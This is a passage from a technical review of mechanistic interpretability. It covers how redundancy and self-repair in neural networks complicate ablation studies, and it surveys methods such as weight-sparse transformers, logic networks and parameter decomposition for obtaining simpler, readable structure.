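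We can run the same test on a network. The direct effect of a part is the change in the output when we alter that part and hold all the others at their original values. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which includes the responses of later parts. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that later parts compensate for the loss. But this comparison doesn't help with A and B if we record only yes or no, because B stays on when we hold it fixed, so the output doesn't change.

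### Pairs, subsets and Shapley values

We have to switch A and B off together to detect them. The interaction between two parts is the damage from removing both, minus the sum of the damage from removing each alone. If losing the answer counts as damage of 1, the interaction between A and B is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In the duplicated network from the first section, removing either copy is enough to lose the answer, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

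Testing pairs of parts reveals only twofold redundancy. If any one of three neurons is enough to implement a rule, removing two of them has no effect. Checking for redundancy of every size would mean testing every subset, and a network with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 attention heads (units that copy information from earlier positions in the text), which form 10,296 pairs and about 2.2 × 10⁴³ subsets.

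Shapley values, which come from game theory, summarise all the subsets in one number per part. We switch the parts on one at a time in a random order, record how much each part adds when it comes on, and average over all possible orders. For part i, this gives

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)], summed over all subsets S without i,

where v(S) is the network's performance with only the parts in S switched on. A supplies the answer if it comes on before B and adds nothing otherwise, so A and B each have a value of ½.

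| | Either neuron is enough | The network needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from removing B | 0 | 1 |
| Damage from removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 |
| Shapley value of each neuron | ½ | ½ |

Shapley values therefore avoid the mistake of treating both neurons as irrelevant, but they don't show whether two parts can replace each other or depend on each other. An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ subsets of n parts, so in practice researchers estimate the values from a sample of them.

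*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that needs less computation, for cases where we already know some of the important parts. It measures the effect of removing each remaining part, first from the intact network and then after removing the known parts, and ranks the parts by how much this effect grows. If A is the known part, removing it raises B's effect from 0 to 1. The growth is the sum of the part's interactions with every combination of the removed parts, so the test doesn't need to measure each interaction separately. After removing three heads from GPT-2 small, testing the other 141 takes 284 evaluations, two for each head and two for reference.

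They also prove that measuring parts one at a time in the intact network may not distinguish a dormant backup from a useless part. They construct a case in which the two have the same activations and gradients, and removing either one alone has no effect.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-studied example of such backups comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Kevin Wang and colleagues. They worked out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. In their account, some heads detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and "name mover heads" copy the remaining name to the output. When they switched off the name movers, other heads that don't normally copy the name did so instead. The researchers called these "backup name mover heads".

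Gong and colleagues measured the effect using the model's score for Mary minus its score for John. Removing three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

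Their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads at similar depths did similar damage, but the figure was then only about 40 per cent, so the result depended on which heads were removed. The method is less convincing elsewhere. Across four kinds of head, its scores agreed with separately measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

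The backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) point out in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that these backups also copy names in more varied text. They are therefore an example of overlap, in which mechanisms with different ranges can handle the same sentence.

### How much language models recover

McGrath and colleagues looked for this behaviour, now usually called self-repair, in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They removed whole layers while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than it had before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrows its heads.

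Late layers of ordinary neurons also responded. They normally lower the score of the leading answer, but they lowered it less after the removal. For removals in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, but this model was trained without it.

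Rushing and Nanda switched off single heads in several models, using ordinary training text instead of one narrow task. They defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the output that isn't lost when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

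Some of the recovery comes from normalisation. Each layer adds its output to a running total, and before the final step the model divides this total by a number that depends on the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up the remaining contributions. Suppose the correct word has a score of 10, of which the removed head supplied 0.5. If the scaling increases by 2 per cent, the new score is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as only a rough guide.

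### Backups and counterweights

Self-repair can also come from parts of the network that oppose the removed head. Suppose a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though nothing has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often account for much of the recovery, and that these neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

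*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), argues that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair in general. They studied four models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families while the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Instead of switching these core neurons off, the researchers moved their activations in steps towards the values they take for the opposite verdict. On a scale where λ = 1 is the intact model, 0 is neutral and −1 is the opposite verdict, the contribution of a later part r was close to a straight line:

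E(λ) = own + γλ.

If γ is negative, the part contributes more as the core signal weakens, and they call it a counterweight. Of the 81 later parts they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, so the parts respond gradually rather than switching on once the core neurons fail. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response, perhaps because shifting a neuron's value changes the size of the running total less than deleting a head does.

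This is good evidence against an emergency mechanism, but the definition of a counterweight is broad. It includes a part that always supports the right answer and adds more support when the signal weakens, as the backup name movers do. The intercept, "own", is more informative about redundancy. It is the part's contribution when the core neurons carry no information about the verdict, so a clearly positive value means the part has another route to the answer. The experiments cover only one task, and the researchers chose the parts because their outputs related to words for truth or falsity.

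Their scale also helps explain why repair estimates differ between studies. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt puts it at a different point on the line, and the point for each method varies between prompts.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of repair and compared Pythia models of different sizes. They used the same kind of sentence about Mary and John, and in each model they removed enough name-copying heads to reduce the margin between the two names by 0.5.

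| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition in the intact model, as a share of the margin | 25% | 5% |
| Share of the loss offset by weaker opposition | 73% | Just over 10% |
| Final fall in the margin | None (a gain of about 0.05) | 0.38 |

Other heads also compensated less in larger models. In a related test, they offset about 80 per cent of the loss that weaker opposition left unrepaired in the smallest model, but only about 9 per cent in the largest. When ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, weaker opposition accounted for 0.32 of the 0.97 recovered, larger contributions from other parts for 0.51, and normalisation for the rest. For this task at least, ablation tests are more reliable in the larger models.

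Parts of a network also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added. The correction grows with the size of the earlier layer's contribution, so removing that layer also removes the correction. They didn't find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

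### Many circuits for one function

Redundancy also increases the number of explanations that fit an intact network. Researchers often explain a behaviour by identifying circuits, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the minimal subgraphs responsible for a task. But the network with A and B has two minimal circuits, one containing A and one containing B. A larger circuit containing both also gives every answer correctly. If k neurons were each enough on their own, 2ᵏ − 1 circuits would give every answer correctly, or 1,023 for ten neurons.

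In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network computed exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran each possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 made no errors. For each of these, they then counted the ways to interpret every neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 536 on average, or about 45,500 in total.

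They also worked in the other direction, starting with two formulas for exclusive-or and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 mappings, including some for each formula, that passed every interchange intervention, the test described in the section on rules, where researchers copy internal values between runs.

One circuit can have several readings. Suppose two neurons both hold the number of inputs that are on, which is 0, 1 or 2. We can read one neuron as OR by counting 1 and 2 as true, and the other as AND by counting only 2 as true. The circuit then computes exclusive-or as "OR but not AND". But we could swap the two readings, and they would fit the later layers just as well.

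Larger networks had many more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in this comparison had only one reading. Training one network on several functions at once reduced the number of readings, though the decline stopped being significant beyond four functions. In a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

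These counts depend partly on the tests. Running a circuit by itself shows that it is sufficient, but not that the network relies on it alone. The search also treated every neuron as a logic gate, even if it actually held a count. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring the steps of an explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer. They also argue that there is one ideal explanation that others should match.

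Choosing the explanation that best matches the network's activations would settle the example of the two counting neurons, because "both neurons hold the count" is a better match than either reading of them as gates. It would also rule out a circuit that leaves out B. But the closest match is the full list of the network's calculations, which is no easier to understand than the network. Any useful explanation has to omit something, and people can reasonably disagree about what to leave out.

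### When two interpretations are equivalent

Some interpretations that seem different may be the same explanation in other words. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) defines two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This definition lets researchers compare two networks without first working out how either operates.

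Their test creates variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which shouldn't change the interpretation. It then checks whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variants than the other network's activations are. If the two networks share an interpretation, each should be closer about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, the score is 0.

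Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They designed four methods that sort the list and two that count its numbers, and built 100 networks for each method. Networks that used the same method scored high against each other. Different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average against each other, but only 0.01 against counting methods. On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

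Redundancy is a problem for this test too, because the test relies on knowing which parts are outside the circuit. If earlier ablations missed a backup, the test would not distinguish networks that have the backup from networks that don't. The Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters came out as equivalent on the test, and Sun and Toneva conclude that studying the smaller one is enough. But Gupta and colleagues found that on the same task, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more compensate for lost heads much less than smaller ones do. An explanation from a small model might therefore describe how a large one normally finds the answer, but not what happens when we damage it.

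### "This part is responsible"

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between showing that a part affects a behaviour, showing what it computes, and showing how the parts depend on one another. An ablation directly tests only the first. If removing a part changes the answer, the answer depended on that part under the conditions of the test. If the answer stays the same, the part may be useless, or something else may have compensated for its removal.

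To claim that a part is irrelevant, researchers need to show that its direct and total effects are both small. The total effect should also stay small when they remove other parts that might do the same job. If either of two parts is enough on its own, the accurate claim is that the pair is responsible. Results can also depend on the ablation method, so a claim is stronger if it holds under more than one method.

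Rushing and Nanda reply that, to find a circuit, researchers only need to know which parts are important, not exactly how important they are. A few parts usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if the model recovers some of the loss. This is reasonable when the recovery is modest, but the three name movers in GPT-2 small would be easy to overlook, since removing all of them reduced the margin by only 11 per cent.

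### "This is the whole mechanism"

A circuit that reproduces every answer of the full network may still be incomplete. To check, we can remove the same parts from both and compare the results. If components A and B redundantly implement the same rule, a circuit that contains A but not B fails this test, because removing A breaks the circuit but not the network.

Gong and colleagues ran this check on the name movers. When they removed these heads, the change in the full model's margin differed from the change in the incomplete circuit's margin by 0.47. Using the full circuit that Wang and colleagues had described, including its backups, reduced the difference to 0.30. Adding the eight heads that their own method ranked highest to the incomplete circuit reduced it to 0.24. Some of the response was still missing, so one round of searching wasn't enough. Similarly, in the OthelloGPT ablations,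 most moves survived the removal of every neuron that the researchers had found for them.

Hu and colleagues describe a mouse experiment that shows how joint removal can reveal redundancy. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex hold the plan. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the pattern for the planned movement, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't return before the wait ended. The comparison indicated that each side could hold the plan and help restore the other. Silencing only one side could have suggested that it restored itself.

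An incomplete circuit can still be useful. As Méloux and colleagues point out, someone may want an explanation only to predict or control what a network does, and several explanations can meet that standard. The circuit with A alone predicts all eight answers of the intact network. It misleads us only about what happens when we remove A, so it would be a poor basis for deciding which neurons to prune.

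### "The network no longer has this ability"

Suppose we set the output weights of both A and B to zero. The network now gives the wrong answer when all three variables are on. Both neurons still compute "x1 and x2", and restoring one weight would bring back the right answer, but a test of the network's answers would suggest that it can no longer recognise "x1 and x2".

Losing a behaviour can also be a side effect of the intervention. Hu and colleagues describe an example in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately stops the birds from singing, because it disrupts other regions that can produce the song without the silenced one. After permanent damage to the same region, the birds recover their song.

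To show that an ability is gone, we need several kinds of evidence. The network should fail on varied inputs, because a backup may respond only to some of them. Reconnecting or stimulating the remaining parts shouldn't restore the behaviour. When retrained, the network should need about as many examples to learn it as a similar network that never had the ability. If it needs far fewer, much of the mechanism was probably still there.

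Claims that an ability has survived intact also need care, because a model's output can understate the damage to its components. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten name-copying heads much less precisely. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the output margin between the two names fell by only 0.54.

For many purposes, testing the output is still enough. A company that wants a model to stop giving a certain kind of answer may only need to know that it no longer does so in normal use. That evidence isn't enough if the company also releases the weights, because other people could retrain the model and reconnect what remains of the mechanism that produced those answers.

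## Methods for obtaining a simpler structure

Many of these difficulties would be smaller if the network had fewer redundant parts. Researchers have tried training ordinary networks to use few weights, building networks out of logical operations, and rewriting networks after training. González and colleagues took the first approach early and on a small scale when they pruned and polarised networks before extracting rules.

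### Limiting the number of weights

A limit on the number of non-zero weights discourages copies of a neuron, whereas weight decay doesn't, as the section on training showed. The table compares the neuron for "x1 and x2" from that section with four copies of it, each with its numbers halved.

| Penalty | One neuron | Four copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (weight decay) | 4 | 4 |
| Sum of absolute values | 4 | 8 |
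| Number of non-zero weights and biases | 4 | 16 |

Gradient descent can't directly reduce the number of nonzero weights, because shrinking a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count the same. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead enforced a limit by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. The models were small transformers trained on Python code, and the limit tightened gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

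They then looked for circuits behind 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that still reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer) when every other part was held at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task, so the rest of the model didn't contain an adequate backup.

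The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so someone could plausibly trace all of them without knowing the task in advance.

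Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. In a very long list, the brackets make up a smaller share of the text, so if this explanation is right, the average should fall too low and the model should close a nested list with only one bracket. The full sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an error is better evidence for an explanation than fitting ordinary examples, and the rules found in arithmetic models couldn't predict those models' errors.

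The bracket circuit is much less isolated, though. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

Two of the model's attention layers write almost the same signal to the same channel. When Gao and colleagues removed the later layer's contribution, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.004, but it rose by only 0.0007 when they replaced that contribution with a rescaled version of the earlier layer's signal. They therefore left the later layer out of the explanation and scaled up the earlier one. This duplication may arise because the method keeps the same fraction of weights non-zero in every matrix. A layer with nothing new to compute can't give its non-zero weights to another layer, so using them to repeat an earlier result has no downside.

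Sparse weights don't guarantee true-or-false neurons either. One node in the bracket task has three meaningful levels: one for text outside a list, one for text inside one list, and one for text inside two. The polarised network in the section on rule extraction also had a neuron with three levels.

### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

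For a model of fixed size, a tighter limit on non-zero weights makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both, because the weights can spread over more neurons. But the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still lists this as a challenge.

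### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

A small circuit that gives the right answers may still misrepresent the model. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two of three tasks, but only some of them did on the third.

Drori then tried a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95 per cent of the time. That is more than the roughly ten nodes needed to choose correctly between "he" and "she", but the model should not have had a circuit for the nonsense task at all. The search had evidently assembled one from parts that the model uses for other things.

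In another test, the right pronoun had to match the gender of the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits repeatedly, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The two people in every example had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the first person's gender or by reversing the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, so it can't have relied on reversal. But many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero on these sentences.

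Normalisation explains some of this, as it explains some self-repair. If ten parts each add a little to the right answer and the search keeps only two, the model can scale up those two until they produce a confident answer alone, so the other eight seem unnecessary. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scaling is only a partial solution, because it made circuits generalise better in one model but worse in another.

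These results are stronger evidence against the method for finding circuits than against sparse training. Drori also set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages, which usually gives larger circuits and may give more faithful ones.

### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied when each weight matters instead of studying circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short descriptions of those places, such as "after a quotation mark", as computer code.

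To test a description f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applied. If L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L(f) the loss when the weight is present only where f applies, then

recovery = 1 − (L(f) − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀).

For a description to count as good, restoring the weight only where the description applied had to recover at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect, and restoring it only elsewhere had to recover no more than 25 per cent. The description also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. The table shows how many of the sampled non-zero weights met this standard reliably on new text.

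| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model from Drori | 9.6% |
| Dense model from Drori | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million parameters (dense) | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because they have the same layout and training text. But even in the best model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights have no reliable description. In the dense models, hardly any single weight has a large effect, as we would expect if each computation is spread over many weights. The low percentages for these models may therefore mean that single weights are the wrong unit to study, rather than that the models have no readable structure.

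### Layers that multiply

A different change to ordinary networks is to replace the ReLU with multiplication. A neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, which gives (w·x)(v·x). If its output weight is a, a layer of such neurons produces

Σ aₙ(wₙ·x)(vₙ·x) = Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where the first sum runs over neurons, the second runs over pairs of inputs, and Mᵢⱼ is the sum of aₙwₙᵢvₙⱼ over all neurons.

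The table of numbers M describes everything the layer contributes to that output, and we can calculate it directly from the weights. A neuron for "x1 and x2" multiplies x1 by x2, so it adds 1 to the entry for that pair. If four copies of the neuron each have a quarter of the output weight, each adds ¼ and the entry is still 1. The table therefore combines exact duplicates, but it also doesn't show how many neurons there were.

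This method becomes harder to apply as networks get deeper. The concept "x1 and x2, or not x3" equals 1 − x3 + x1·x2·x3, which includes a product of three inputs. One bilinear layer can multiply only two inputs together, so the network needs a second layer. The combined table for two layers has an entry for every set of up to four inputs, and each further layer doubles the maximum number of inputs in a product.

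### Deep and shallow rule networks

Ordinary neurons can be hard to read as rules, so another approach is to make every neuron a rule from the start. Beck and Fürnkranz built networks in which layers of ANDs alternate with layers of ORs, and each connection is either present or absent. The training algorithm tests changing each connection in turn, makes the change that most improves accuracy on a small batch of examples, and repeats until no change improves accuracy.

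They wanted to know whether structured rules are easier to learn than flat ones, so they generated 20 concepts with ten inputs, which they called a to j. One concept takes nine rules and 24 literals in DNF, but only 12 literals in this form:

(((b and i) or c or j) and ((not b and i) or not d or h)) or (b and d and f and h).

The shorter formula isn't necessarily easier to find. By one count, a structured network for this concept needs at least 215 connections set correctly, compared with 189 for a flat one, because the structured network has more layers of possible connections.

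They trained each network on half of the 1,024 possible inputs, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves. For comparison, they ran the standard programs Ripper, which learns flat rules, and CART, which learns decision trees.

| Method | Average accuracy | Concepts with no test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rule network, five hidden layers | 94.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Rule network, three hidden layers | 95.0% | 0 of 20 |
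| Rule network, one hidden layer (flat) | 93.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Ripper | 95.9% | 3 of 20 |
| CART | 96.4% | 3 of 20 |

At least one deep network beat the flat one on 16 of the 20 concepts. This is evidence that deep structure helps, since all three rule networks used the same training method. But CART's lead over the best deep network was larger than that network's lead over the flat one, so a better search method mattered at least as much as depth. No method reliably learned the complete concept, although none of the concepts needed more than 20 rules.

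The concepts also came from randomly generated deep rule networks, which may favour deep learners. Beck and Fürnkranz left out parity, even though structure greatly shortens its description. Knowing whether x4 and x5 are equal doesn't help determine the parity of all the inputs until we know the others, so building that intermediate concept brings no immediate gain to a method that makes one improvement at a time.

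### Logical neurons trained by gradient descent

Gradient descent needs neurons whose outputs change smoothly. Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, treat each weight as a probability that a condition belongs to a rule. If cᵢ is the probability that condition i is true and aᵢ is the probability that the rule requires it, an AND neuron's basic output is

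Π (1 − aᵢ(1 − cᵢ)), multiplied over all conditions i.

When every aᵢ is 0 or 1, this is an ordinary AND of the required conditions. Values in between make training difficult. If 20 conditions are false and each has a weight of 0.5, the output is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, and the gradient for each weight is almost zero. More layers make this worse.

Perreault and colleagues use only two main layers, which form a disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs). They start with 128 possible rules and assign new random weights to any rule that has stopped learning. After training, they round each weight to −1, 0 or 1, remove weights that don't help, and delete redundant rules. Redundancy is useful during training because many random rules give the method more chances to find a good one.

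The method recovered exactly the rules for whether X had won in finished games of tic-tac-toe. The complete formula has eight rules, one for each winning line, and each rule has three conditions. An earlier network with logical neurons used a weighted sum as its last step, and it spread the same concept over many rules that made sense only in combination. Making each neuron a logic gate is therefore not enough to make a network readable.

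In a second task, the method had to discover how on-or-off variables determine one another's next values. It predicted these values with more than 97 per cent accuracy after training on 16 per cent of the data. High accuracy on this task doesn't by itself show that the method found the true rules.

In *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, Wei and Zhu (2024) let each neuron learn whether to be an AND or an OR, which can shorten a rule set. For example, a concept that requires at least one input from each of ten separate pairs takes ten clauses as an AND of ORs, but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules as an OR of ANDs. They also replace the product with a minimum for AND and a maximum for OR to avoid vanishing gradients.

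They report better accuracy, simpler rules and faster training than 25 other methods on 13 data sets. But their network's last layer is again a weighted sum. In their example of a loan application, a rule for approval and a rule for rejection each contribute to both scores, and the higher score wins. Someone who reads only the rules can't tell what the network will decide when several apply.

### Neurons with whole-number weights

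Łukasiewicz logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, links neurons to formulas more directly. Its AND is max(0, x + y − 1), the same function that the ReLU neuron in the first section computes, and its OR is min(1, x + y). A neuron that limits its output to between 0 and 1 can compute either one exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1 and its bias has the right value.

Whole-number weights alone don't ensure a simpler structure. With three inputs of weight 1, a bias of −2 gives AND and a bias of 0 gives OR. A bias of −1 gives "at least two of the three", which takes three rules in DNF. The extra rules come from the rule language, as Towell and Shavlik found with ordinary threshold neurons.

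In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) tested three ways of training such networks. Only one recovered small formulas exactly, finding "x1, and if x3 then x6" in 1 of 10 attempts and "if x4 then x6, and if x6 then x2" in 5 of 10. The other two always ended with whole-number weights, but their average F1 scores were 0.55 or lower, and one of them usually ended up giving the same answer for every input.

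The most successful example is MONK-3, a test problem about robots with features such as body shape and jacket colour. One network reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and produced a very short formula that is true, in effect, when the robot has neither a certain body shape nor a certain jacket colour. The average accuracy over ten networks was only 71.4 per cent.

The network most likely found a simpler rule that is wrong for a small, specific group of robots. The formula "not octagonal and no blue jacket" omits the true concept's second clause, under which a robot also gets a yes if its jacket is green and it is holding a sword. This clause changes the answer for 12 of the 432 possible robots, which matches the remaining error rate of 2.8 per cent. Leandro takes the formula to be the true rule and attributes these errors to noise in the data, but the standard definition of the problem adds noise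 only to the training examples.

### Removing arbitrary coordinates

The third approach starts from a network that has already learned the task. Some of the complexity in its weights may come only from the way it stores numbers. Suppose a recurrent network reads 0s and 1s and outputs the sum of the last two. It could keep the current symbol in u and the previous one in v, and output u + v. But it could equally well store

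p = 0.8u + 0.6v and q = −0.6u + 0.8v.

With x as the next symbol, its update rules would then be

p′ = 0.8x + 0.48p − 0.36q and q′ = −0.6x + 0.64p − 0.48q,

and its output would be 1.4p + 0.2q. Both versions give the same answers to every sequence, but only the first looks like a program.

Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI Black Box*, automated the step from p and q back to u and v. They trained recurrent networks on 62 small algorithmic tasks and simplified the weights by changing coordinates in ways that leave the output the same. They then looked for a grid of whole numbers in the hidden states. In the example, the four possible states are (0, 0), (0.8, −0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.4, 0.2) in terms of p and q, but in terms of u and v they are the corners of a square with whole-number coordinates. When the states are whole numbers, the network can be written as a finite table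 of updates, and a search for short formulas turns the table into code. The procedure produced a correct program for 32 of the tasks.

A change of coordinates can also expose duplication. If the network had a third number that always equalled u, all its states would lie in a plane, and suitable coordinates would make the third number zero. But the procedure needs hidden states that form a regular grid, so it doesn't suit networks that use continuous quantities or store their states irregularly. Ordinary ReLU layers also allow fewer changes of coordinates, because rotating the values before a ReLU generally changes the result.

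### Splitting weights into components

Parameter decomposition also rewrites the weights, as a sum of simple components chosen so that the network needs only a few of them to process any one input. It isn't meant to produce a complete program.

The six-neuron layer from the section on feature channels shows what this could achieve. Its weights form a table with 18 non-zero entries, which is the sum of three components, one for each clause. The component for "x1 and x2" connects those two inputs to neurons 1, 2 and 3. If only x1 and x2 are on, we can delete the other two components without changing any neuron's value. Listing the rules by neuron gave 21 rules, but this description has three components, each of which includes all the copies of one clause.

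Standard linear algebra can't always find such components. The layer with twelve clauses on nine neurons has twelve components, but methods that split a table into independent parts can return at most nine. The search therefore has to rely on few clauses being active at once. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes another approach and splits each weight matrix of a trained model into two *sparse* factors. For the six-neuron layer, one factor could list each clause's inputs and the other its neurons, with 15 non-zero entries in total instead of 18.

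The test for which components an input needs has to be strict. Suppose three components contribute 2, 1 and −3 to an output. Deleting all three leaves the output unchanged, so they look unnecessary, although each has an effect. A parameter decomposition researcher, commenting on Drori's article, reports similar problems in circuits built from such components. Deleting only one or two of the three would change the output, so the proposed remedy is to delete random subsets, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible. The same subset has to be deleted for a whole batch of inputs. Otherwise the search for damaging subsets could exploit random noise and reject even a correct circuit.

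Stricter tests don't remove every concern. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that a learned decomposition might reflect the pressure to find simple components as well as the model's actual computation.

Cross-layer transcoders, another way to rewrite a model, also have this problem. They replace a model's neurons with sparse features, much as Zhang did for Othello, but each feature can contribute directly to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a small logical model whose mechanism is known, and finds that they can turn a computation with several steps into a sum of one-step computations. For example, suppose a model first computes h from "x1 and x2", then computes "h and x3". A transcoder might instead connect all three inputs directly to the answer. The result would be equally accurate, but it would turn a structured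 rule set into a flat one and hide h. Someone who used it to predict the effect of switching off h would get the wrong answer.

### Whether a simple model explains the original

A rewritten network at least starts from the weights people want to understand. A sparse or logical network is a different network, so we may learn nothing about the dense model from its simplicity. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models do poorly on largely the same words and symbols, agreeing about as strongly as two dense models with different random starting weights. But similar errors don't imply similar parts, as the two nearly identical skull pictures in the first section showed.

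The shared mistake on long lists is stronger evidence because it follows from a particular mechanism, but dense models could make the same mistake for other reasons.

The researchers also trained sparse models with "bridges" that translate activations between each sparse model and an existing dense one. They changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to its signal for a single one, translated the change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

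Sutter and colleagues proved that very flexible maps between models can produce trivial matches. The translation from sparse to dense is linear, which limits this risk. But training pushed the sparse model to imitate the dense one, and two successful interventions don't show that the dense model performs the same steps. It could use several redundant mechanisms that respond to the same signal.

### Readable intermediate concepts

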